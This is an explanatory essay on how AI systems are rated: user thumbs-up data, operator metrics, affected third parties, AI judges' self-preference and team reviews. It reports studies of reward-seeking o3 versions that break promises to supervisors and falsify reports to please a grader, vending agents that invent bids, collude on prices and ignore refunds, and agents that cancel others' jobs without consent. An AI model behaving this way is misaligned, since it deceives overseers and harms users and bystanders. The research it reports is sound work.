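*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at ratings outside the laboratory. In the study, led from Anthropic, the researchers searched conversations with the company's Claude models for "disempowerment", where a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. They could rarely observe this directly, so they mostly measured the potential for it, such as a chatbot confirming that a user is the target of a conspiracy, declaring a partner "toxic", or writing a breakup message word for word.

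An AI classifier examined about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It found severe potential for distorted beliefs in roughly 1 in 1,300 of them, for distorted value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild forms were much more common, with each type occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations.

To study ratings, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The pattern held across all subjects, so more generous ratings for conversations about relationships don't fully explain it.

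Some conversations contained signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user sending a message that the AI system drafted and coming back to say that it "wasn't me". In these conversations, approval fell well below average for distorted actions and value judgments, but it stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, which they had no reason to regret while they still held it. Sharma and colleagues point out that signs of the first two harms often include regret, which would explain the low ratings.

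A user's rating therefore depends heavily on when the user gives it. A thumbs-up right after a reply records how the reply felt, while a rating a week later can also reflect what happened when the user acted on it. The landlord's clerk might approve of a quickly drafted letter on Monday and think worse of it on Thursday, after three applicants have called to ask what it meant.

Unlike the experiments, these data leave open how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who confide in a chatbot may rate it more favorably whatever it writes. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They collected 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, and had the model score them. Selecting the highest-scoring replies barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. So the bias in raw thumbs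 data need not fully carry over into training, though this preference model didn't correct the problem either.

### Politeness toward the system that asks

Reeves and Nass (1996) argue that readers would be kinder about a book if its author phoned to ask what they thought of it than if someone else did, and that people extend the same courtesy to computers. A chatbot that asks users to rate its own reply is in a similar position to that author.

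In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) had 30 people each do a task on a text-based computer. Some then rated the computer's performance on the same machine, some on an identical machine, and some on paper. Those who used the same machine gave higher ratings that varied less. A second experiment, also with 30 people but using computers that spoke, found the same result. Each condition had perhaps ten people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

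Other experiments suggest that courtesy toward machines has limits. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people made more effort to defer to an interviewer, or to engage and appease it, when they thought it was human than when they thought it was a computer. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, also challenged the idea that people treat programs much as they treat people. Both findings are consistent with people being a little polite to computers and much more polite to humans.

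If users were equally polite to every system, scores would rise and the ranking would stay the same, but the scores would be closer together, making good and bad replies harder to tell apart. The computers in the 1990s experiments could not hold a conversation as current chatbots can. People might be more polite to chatbots for that reason, or less polite if they have grown used to rating software.

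An operator could easily test whether asking for ratings through the agent raises them. The landlord could give every clerk the same 50 letters and randomly assign each clerk to score them in the agent's chat window or on a separate web form. If the average were 4.3 in the chat window and 4.0 on the form, asking through the agent would be adding about 0.3 points. The landlord would need to promise both groups the same anonymity, so that fear of the employer can't explain the gap.

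### What training on ratings does to the model

A model trained for reward can learn to do what its developer intended, or it can learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and introduces a way to measure it. The grader in that study is the automated process that scores a model's code during training.

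The method changes what the model believes about people's preferences and then looks for changes in its behavior. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewards one of two equally good ways of writing a piece of code (call it style A), while users prefer style B. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

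grader gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A − rate of style A when users prefer A

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero. A positive gap means that it sides with the grader, and a negative one means that it sides with users. (For the main results, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds, so that a habit which is already very common or very rare can still show a change.)

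They applied this to four successive versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader in conflicts with either users or OpenAI's leadership. The increase was clear on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others. The versions differed much less when the conflict was between users and leadership, so training had apparently made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

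The most striking test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking the promise. This is how often it broke the promise, depending on what the documents had taught it about the grader and OpenAI's leadership:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
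| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Under the second belief, the late version looks more honest than the early one. A reviewer who saw only those results would rate it higher, even though its honesty depends much more than the early version's on what it expects the grader to reward. In a second test, where a model could falsify reports, the late version's behavior again depended far more on its beliefs about the grader.

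To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a known party. It generally identified that party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this more to the model's training than to the measurement. The result still calls for some caution in comparing graders with users. These versions of o3 also lacked the safety training that a released model would receive.

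No users rated anything in this study, so it doesn't directly show how thumbs-up data affect a model, but the incentive is similar. If users' approval is the reward, a model can score well by learning what users approve of, including flattery and false confidence that they fail to notice. People whose opinions are not part of the reward, such as the applicants who receive the landlord's letters, have no comparable influence on its behavior.

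This also affects how far the landlord can trust later ratings. Suppose the landlord trains the agent on clerks' scores, and its average rises from 4.0 to 4.5. Some of the rise may come from better work, and some from the agent learning what clerks like. To separate the two, the landlord needs a measure that wasn't used in training, such as the audit of letters against files, and should keep it out of future training. Even that may fail if the agent recognizes the test. In some of the transcripts that Højmark and colleagues selected as examples, a model sided with users because it guessed that graders would reward that.

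### What users know that others don't

Still, users are often the only people who know what they were trying to do. Suppose a clerk asks the landlord's AI agent to draft a letter to an applicant who has mentioned fleeing a violent partner, and the agent declines because the subject is sensitive. An outside reviewer might count the refusal as appropriate caution, but the clerk knows that the request was routine and that the applicant is waiting for an answer. Because no letter was written, the landlord won't find the failure in the sample of outgoing letters they read, and the applicant has no wording to object to. The clerk's thumbs-down would be almost the only record of the failure.

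OpenAI still says its thumbs data is often useful and that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". It released the GPT-4o update partly because a small group of trial users liked it. In the two days after the release, it monitored feedback from a much larger group of users, along with other signals, and that feedback may have contributed to its decision to withdraw the update.

But a thumbs-down doesn't identify what went wrong. The clerk may press it because the agent refused a reasonable request, or because it correctly warned that the clerk's shortlist broke the landlord's rules. An operator can separate these cases by asking what the clerk wanted and whether the agent did it, and only then how satisfied the clerk was. The people who chose among three chatbots gave different answers about which understood them and which advised them well, so users can handle more than one question.

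Asking users better questions and following up later would recover much of what a quick rating misses, but not the mistakes that users never discover, such as a misread foreign credit record.

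## What operators and affected third parties can judge

An operator can find some of the mistakes that users never discover. Suppose the landlord's screening agent misreads a document in one application out of 500. A clerk who handles 50 applications a week has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one such mistake in a week, and will probably take it for a fluke. The landlord's records of 3,000 applications should contain about six. If all six applicants had foreign credit records, the landlord would know to check how the agent handles applications like theirs.

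### What operators can see

Operators have the logs of every conversation, the bill for each task and the complaints. They also know the instructions they gave, so they can check whether the system followed them. The landlord, unlike a clerk or an applicant, can list every applicant whose income was below three times the rent and see whether the agent turned them all down. But this check doesn't show whether the income rule is fair, and the landlord who wrote it is the least likely to question it.

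Logs can also show how an agent reached its answer. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) tested agents that make purchasing decisions with access to a user's private information, and found that they can act against the user's interests even when told to serve them. The study recorded the options and prices each agent proposed and the tools it used, which helps show what information it consulted and in what order. A traveler who sees only an expensive flight suggestion can't tell whether the agent looked through their finances first.

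Operators also fail to use much of the information they have. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that many organizations lack the skills and methods to turn user reviews, requests for redress and other outside feedback into changes to their products.

### What operators' incentives hide

Operators tend to measure what they pay for. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of customer service chats and had cut the time to resolve a request from 11 minutes to under 2. It also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people again. One executive's remark doesn't show how much worse the service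 became for customers, but none of the 2024 figures had indicated a problem with quality.

A count of resolved cases can mislead because it doesn't distinguish people who give up from people who are satisfied. Suppose the agent rejects 1,000 applicants and 900 of them don't write back within two weeks. The landlord's software counts those 900 cases as resolved, a rate of 90%. If 200 of the silent applicants had an objection but saw no way to raise it, the true rate is 70%.

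In Vending-Bench, a simulation run by the testing company Andon Labs, AI models manage vending machines for a year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of $11,182, but invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The competing models also began to coordinate their prices by email, although GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). An owner who compared only the final balances would choose Claude Opus 5 without learning that it had ignored customers' complaints. The simulation can't measure how often agents in real businesses behave this way.

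Sometimes a user's agent has to work through a platform that another company runs for its own ends. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tests whether 17 open-weight models stay faithful to the user in that situation. The agents' behavior depended more on the platform's requests for data and the user's consent rules than on how the platform ranked its options. The platform may count extra data as a success, while the user sees which option the agent picked but may not see what data it disclosed.

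### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

Operators and users have at least chosen to deal with the system. Research on self-driving cars shows how people's judgments change when they imagine being someone who hasn't. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans about crashes in which a car must kill either its passenger or people on the road. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

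The participants preferred different cars for themselves. In the third survey, they imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale of 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that minimized deaths. In the fourth survey, they divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They gave the program that would kill its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a choice for other people's cars, and 33 as a choice for their own. Regulation didn't solve the problem, because the median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 to 21 if the government required such sacrifices.

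A manufacturer that judged its software by sales would conclude that people want cars to protect passengers first. But the same people would say the opposite if asked as members of the public. The purchases were hypothetical and the participants were online workers paid 25 cents each, so the exact numbers matter less than the gap between the two answers.

Later experiments separated the roles by assigning people to them at random. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, asked Americans to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer, and to decide which of two people the car should kill. Among the 609 whose answers they analyzed in their first study, these were the results:

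| Imagined role | Chose to sacrifice the pedestrian |
| --- | --- |
| Pedestrian | 22.8% |
| Observer | 30.7% |
| Passenger | 32.4% |

Most people in every role spared the pedestrian, even those who would die as the passenger. Time pressure made a bigger difference than role. Of the people who had to answer within about five seconds, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those with time to think. But in all six online studies, people in the passenger role were more likely to sacrifice the pedestrian than people in the pedestrian role, with odds 1.55 to 1.86 times as high, although in two of the studies the difference could have been chance.

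Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, varied the number of lives at stake in four experiments with 1,390 people in Germany. People in the pedestrian's place were always the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and people in the passenger's place were the least willing. But as the number of lives on one side grew, people in every role increasingly preferred to save the larger group, even if it meant their own death. A fifth experiment, which asked indirectly so that each person's answer stayed hidden, ruled out that participants were only trying to look unselfish.

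In these experiments, whether the observers answered more like the passengers or the pedestrians depended partly on how many of each were in danger. When one passenger faced five or ten pedestrians, the observers' answers did not differ reliably from the pedestrians'. In one of the two experiments with several passengers and a single pedestrian, the observers answered much as the passengers did. An operator who asks neutral outsiders to speak for affected third parties may therefore get a judgment about the greater good, which can differ from what the affected people would say.

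*Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* put people in virtual reality as passengers or pedestrians, and also found that pedestrians preferred the car to sacrifice its passenger. It cites a suggestion from earlier research that the gap between what people approve of and what they would buy might close if they explicitly considered both positions. An operator could easily try this by asking clerks to score a letter once as its sender and once as its recipient.

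In the randomized experiments, everyone had the same facts and chance decided who took which role, so the differences between roles can't come from better information or from the kind of person who becomes a pedestrian. By contrast, applicants who notice factual errors that clerks miss do have better information. But a clerk and an applicant could agree on everything in a file and still disagree about whether the agent should reject borderline cases, because only the applicant stands to lose an apartment, and an audit would not settle that disagreement. However, the experiments concern imagined deaths, and a person's position may affect judgments of everyday service much less.

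### Recommender systems

Designers of recommender systems, which suggest songs, products or jobs, have thought longer than most about whom a system affects besides its users. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three groups: consumers who receive recommendations, providers of the recommended items, and the company that runs the system. Recommendations also affect people further away, such as a songwriter who earns royalties when listeners play another artist's recording of her song, or a concert venue that gains or loses business as listeners discover new acts. A system that recommends children's books to teachers also affects the children who read them, though they don't use the system themselves.

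Different groups need different measures. In Burke and colleagues' hypothetical music service, success for listeners is measured by ratings and reviews, for songwriters by royalties and exposure, and for venues by ticket sales. The groups' goals can also conflict. A service may earn more by favoring popular artists, which makes new ones harder to find, and high ratings from listeners wouldn't reveal that problem.

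The field has categorized stakeholders but has little data on most of them. Burke and colleagues report that typical datasets contain little or no information about anyone except consumers, and that evaluation methods almost exclusively measure outcomes for users. Companies also seldom discuss the other interests that shape their recommendations. Spotify is an exception, telling users that commercial considerations, such as the cost of content, may influence what it recommends. A company may have a legitimate reason to withhold some results from providers, who could use them to game the system.

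### Agents that serve one person at another's cost

An AI agent can affect outsiders more directly than a recommender does, because it acts. Some tests of agents treat the outsider mainly as a threat to the user. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) considers agents that negotiate bills or cancel subscriptions by phone, where the person on the other end may flatter the agent or invent a deadline to win concessions. It argues that an agent's habit of helping whoever it talks to is wrong on such calls. That habit is a weakness, but a loyalty score alone can't show whether the agent treated the other person fairly.

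Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured the cost to a bystander instead. They used empowerment, which is how much a person's actions determine what happens next. Suppose a bystander can walk through any of four doors, each leading to a different room. If all four choices are equally likely, the bystander's empowerment is 2 bits. If an assistant moves boxes in front of two of the doors, choosing either of those leaves the bystander standing in place, and empowerment drops to 1.5 bits. The harm to the bystander is

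disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

where the reference assistant might, for example, act at random. Both quantities are totals over the whole simulation, with later moments counting for less.

The researchers trained simulated assistants to increase only the user's empowerment in small grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the worlds. The rate changed greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. The assistants were not language models, and the simulated bystanders couldn't adapt to them as people might. The method is attractive because it needs no rating from the bystander, but somebody has to include the bystander in the simulation.

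Language-model agents can also get in one another's way when each serves a different person. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which every user had their own agent with a single agent that served all the users. They tested five models in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers competed to add fixes to shared software before a deadline, urgent patients sought appointments at a fully booked clinic, and friends shared a food order or a travel booking. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, where the team's agents could send one another messages:

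| Setting | Measure | One agent for all | One agent per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget | Value of completed jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Shared software | Value of fixes added in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent followed it about twice as often as the teams did.

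Most of the people who lost out in these simulations were other users, but the clinic included someone closer to an affected third party. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move a patient with a routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues counted a success only if that patient also got a new appointment. If they had checked only whether the urgent patient was booked, an agent that did not rebook the displaced patient would have scored just as well.

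A good total can also hide what happened to individuals. With the shared computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than other runs of the same scenario. An operator who looked only at the total would have approved. (An AI judge decided what counted as consent, and the researchers did not check its decisions against human judgments.)

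With separate agents, Opus 5's success rate rose to 95.3%, above that of the single agent, when the researchers instructed each clinic agent to book a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. But someone had to see the whole clinic to know which instructions were missing, and perhaps nobody does if each agent belongs to a different company.

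### Why affected third parties leave no ratings

Third parties affected by an agent's work usually have no feedback button, because the buttons are in the user's window. This follows from how developers build assistants. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a standard chat format has a single role for human input, and that training commonly reduces people's preferences to one overall score.

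Researchers have also paid less attention to outsiders. Chen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of assistants that came to involve someone besides their main user. They recorded 123 roles for these additional people, of which only 23 were indirect, such as a person whose details were in a user's mailbox or whose voice a microphone picked up. That probably understates the interest in affected third parties, because Chen and colleagues count another 41 roles, held by people who communicated with a user through the assistant, as direct. The rejected applicant might belong to this second group. Even so, the two groups together make up only about half the total.

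Many affected people don't know there is an AI to rate. A former landlord who receives no reply to a reference can't tell whether a clerk lost it or an AI agent misread it. An applicant may suspect that software was involved but not know which company made it.

The harm may also be too small for any one person to report. Suppose the agent sends 2,000 former landlords a confusing request that takes each of them ten minutes to deal with. Together they lose about 333 hours, but few will complain, while the time the clerks save appears in the landlord's accounts. Other harms are large but fall on people far removed from the company that caused them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a new model that makes cyberattacks easier, where the victims and institutions bear most of the harm, rather than the developer or its users.

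One agent can also repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the expected harm from an agent as a product:

expected harm = probability of failure × exposure × authority to act × propagation

and adds it up over everyone the action reaches. Propagation is what most distinguishes an agent's error from a clerk's. A clerk who misreads one page places one bad order, but an agent that misreads it places every order that depends on the page until somebody corrects it or stops the agent. Affected people can't get a remedy until someone traces the harm to whoever is responsible, which is hard for a person who sees only one of those orders.

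Some effects appear too late for tests of the system's immediate output to detect. Schwartz and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks measure only direct effects, such as an inaccurate answer, and not the longer-term consequences of using a system. For example, the agent's income rule could gradually drive nurses out of a neighborhood without any individual letter looking wrong.

### Substitutes for a feedback button

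The simplest substitute is a way to complain. The AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, recommends that organizations let users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes, and that they use those reports in evaluating the system. But people will complain only if they know that an AI system was involved, know who operates it and think complaining is worth the effort. That excludes the former landlord, and probably most applicants who are busy looking for another apartment.

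Under the European Union's AI Act, anyone with reason to believe that a company has broken the Act's rules can complain to a national authority without going through the operator. People can also demand an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them and that rely on a system the Act classes as high-risk. The list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not private renting, so the applicant's rights may depend on what the agent assesses. Most of the rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit.

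The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including deaths and breaches of fundamental rights. Because the provider has to file these reports, they can cover people who would never complain. The reports leave out harms the provider doesn't notice and small harms to many people, such as the wasted ten minutes.

Affected people can also help decide what counts as good behavior before anyone scores it. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held hour-long online workshops with blind and partially sighted people in Britain and with residents of two Indian states, Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Participants explained how AI-generated pictures should and should not show objects they knew well, such as a guide cane or a Keralan snake boat. The researchers turned these explanations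 into scoring guides, then explored whether an AI model could apply them and found several limitations.

A scoring guide lets a few people's knowledge influence the evaluation of thousands of outputs they will never see. For example, former applicants might write that a rejection letter must name the document that decided the case. But the method includes only people who are invited and have an hour to spare. Johnson and colleagues chose communities that members of their own team belonged to, and they treated participants as experts on their own experience, not as representatives of their whole community.

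A random panel comes closer to representing a whole group. Suppose 18 of the landlord's 1,800 rejected applicants complain. The landlord pays a random 200 of the 1,800 to answer a few questions, and 30 say they couldn't tell why the agent turned them down. That suggests about 270 of the 1,800 couldn't tell, 15 times the number who complained. The panel reaches people who would have stayed silent, though some will ignore the invitation. It can't reach anyone missing from the landlord's records, including people who never applied because they'd heard about the income rule.

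Independent assessors can gather judgments from more than one group. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a review that examines both a system's results and the process that produced the system, with interview questions for everyone from company leaders to affected communities. Their paper, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, uses "third-party" to mean independent of the system's makers and operators. They tried the review on a private company's tool for labeling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. This early evidence suggests that such a review can find problems specific to a system, but it doesn't yet show that affected people end up better off.

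An assessor can interview only the people someone has thought to include, and the landlord's list of stakeholders would probably include applicants and clerks. The agent's logs contain the names of everyone it wrote to and everyone whose documents it read, so an assessor who sampled from the logs would also find the former landlord.

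## AI systems as raters of themselves and of each other

Operators who can't read every letter or log often give the job to an AI model, mainly because it is cheap. This can be the agent itself or a second model acting as its peer. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human raters would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. At that price, the landlord could have all 3,000 rejection letters checked instead of reading 20.

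### How a model judges a piece of work

The judge is normally an ordinary language model. Its prompt contains the work, instructions for judging, and any background it needs, such as the applicant's file. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes three formats. In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two letters. In direct assessment, it scores a single letter. With a rubric, it answers yes or no on each criterion, such as whether the letter names the document that decided the case.

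The order of the options can affect a model's choice in pairwise comparisons. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which five models chose between a description written by a person and one written by a model. In the runs that recorded the order, position alone decided a median of 40% of the items, meaning that the judge chose the first text in both orders or the second text in both. Researchers therefore often run each comparison in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

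### Telling self-preference from better work

A model that usually picks its own answer may be biased, or its answers may be better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, separated the two by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practicing US physicians, and then each ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. With 1 as the best rank, the measure is

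rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

| Model | Average rank from all eight judges | Rank bias | Rivals it ranked below its own answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
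| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The last column doesn't show this for the Qwen models, because they still ranked their own answers low. The rank bias, in turn, can understate favoritism in models that the other judges rank near the top. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so its bias of 0.97 is close to the largest possible.

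The bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the models judged simulated consultations with patients. In both cases, a model can disagree with the other judges without being wrong. If it has information about a new treatment guideline that the other judges lack, it will use that information in its answer and rightly rank the answer higher than they do. Ansari and colleagues have not finished the physician review that could settle such cases.

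Pombal and colleagues avoided this problem by using criteria that a computer can check, such as whether a piece of code passes a test. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and measured how often each judge marked them as met. On code, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own answers as those of unrelated models. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for one large Qwen model. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time, so a judge can be very accurate overall even if most of its few mistakes favor its own answers. On a test of following simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, most ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

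A judge may also pass its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem, in which case it would pass anyone's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning on average, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. On math problems, Llama 3.1 70B treated its own wrong answers slightly worse than other models'. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control.

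That low figure is based mostly on models from 2024 and earlier, and the larger ones tended to show more bias. Pombal and colleagues also compared how the judge treated its own failures with how it treated others', and GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands and zero in the easiest. Newer models can clearly be biased, but the size of the bias varies so much by model and task that no standard correction would work.

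Even the direction of self-preference varies between models. Yang and colleagues had 20 models choose between answers that two outside models had scored as equally good. Eight favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. Each pair was shown in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74% of cases. When neither answer was its own, it chose an arbitrarily designated one both times in 43% of cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19% and 42%. The second figure is a baseline that accounts for how often a judge has a firm preference. It doesn't correct for other biases, such as a general liking for long answers, which would look like self-preference in a judge that also writes long answers.

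### Familiar style instead of self-regard

Employees also tend to rate themselves higher than their bosses rate them, but they know the work is theirs and may have a raise at stake. The models in the medical study were not told which answer was theirs. When Ansari and colleagues put the models' names on the answers to 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. If the models had been knowingly favoring their own work, the names should have increased the bias. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) had already pointed out that a model can prefer text it wrote without recognizing it as its own.

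Style explains part of self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared judges' scores with separate estimates of quality, and by Żatuchin's account, rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), replacing words with synonyms also reduced it. But when the judge paraphrased the answers, which should have removed the remaining differences in style, self-preference rose. The paper attributes this to the judge then favoring the answer it agreed with. If so, the landlord's agent could misread a foreign credit record, write a letter based on the mistake, and approve the letter because it would make the same mistake again.

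A model that judges other models' work may still be biased. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges never scored their own output, yet they favored models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, according to Żatuchin. Models from different companies can also share a bias. In the experiment that Żatuchin reanalyzed, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. A model's preference was less than two points stronger when it judged its own text, a difference that could be due to chance. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. Replacing a judge with a rival company's model may remove the self-preference but keep the larger bias toward AI-written text.

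Some of the bias may still depend on a model's identity. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) argues that self-identification drives self-preference, though it acknowledges that a model might only be playing the role its prompt describes. In either case, the usual remedies for inflated self-ratings, such as changing the stakes, don't obviously apply to a model. A panel of several models is more promising. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

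### A 360-degree review for AI agents

*360°REA* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies the workplace review directly. A leader agent splits a task among three to five crew agents. Each crew agent reviews its own work and its peers' work, and the leader reviews everyone's. The agents use these written comments to revise their work over two rounds. Afterward, each agent records short lessons for later tasks, and the leader uses a separate model's evaluation of the final result to record lessons for the whole team. The design is closer to a developmental review than to an appraisal, since a bad review doesn't get an agent removed.

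The researchers tested the system, running on GPT-4, on 100 creative writing tasks and 50 travel plans. Each story had to work in the answers to several trivia questions, and a language model scored how insightful it was. They also removed one kind of review at a time:

| Version | Required answers included | Insightfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 87.0% | 72.8 |
| Without self-review | 86.2% | 68.7 |
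| Without the leader's review | 85.1% | 71.9 |
| Without peer review | 84.8% | 67.5 |
| Without any reviews | 84.1% | 67.1 |
| GPT-4 alone | 77.1% | 66.3 |

Of the reviews, peer review helped most, but all the reviews together added only 2.9 of the 9.9 points by which the system beat GPT-4 alone at including the answers. The rest came from other features, such as dividing the work and storing lessons. Three human annotators also preferred the full system's stories and travel plans to those of GPT-4 and a rival system. The tests measured whether the work improved, not whether the reviews were accurate. All the agents ran on the same model, so peers could differ in their assignments but not in their training.

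### When mutual review doesn't make a team safer

The results were worse when the goal was safety. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose how to trade one against the other.

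Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, built programs that detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs. The researchers then required a reviewer to approve each programmer's part. They tried using separate reviewers, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review the work. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these changes reliably closed the gap.

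The best results came from making one programmer the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change anyone's code, and having the manager write a safety document before dividing up the work. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged over five models. The second task was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation.

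| Change | Sepsis | News recommender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

A safety lead alone made little difference on the recommender task, so naming one does not work in every case. On the sepsis task, the lead seems to have helped because an agent then ran the finished program on real data, noticed the missed patients and tried to fix the problem. Agents in ordinary teams did this less often, and some that noticed the harm treated it as another agent's job. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. They tested only Claude models, and the behavior explained much less of the gap on the recommender task.

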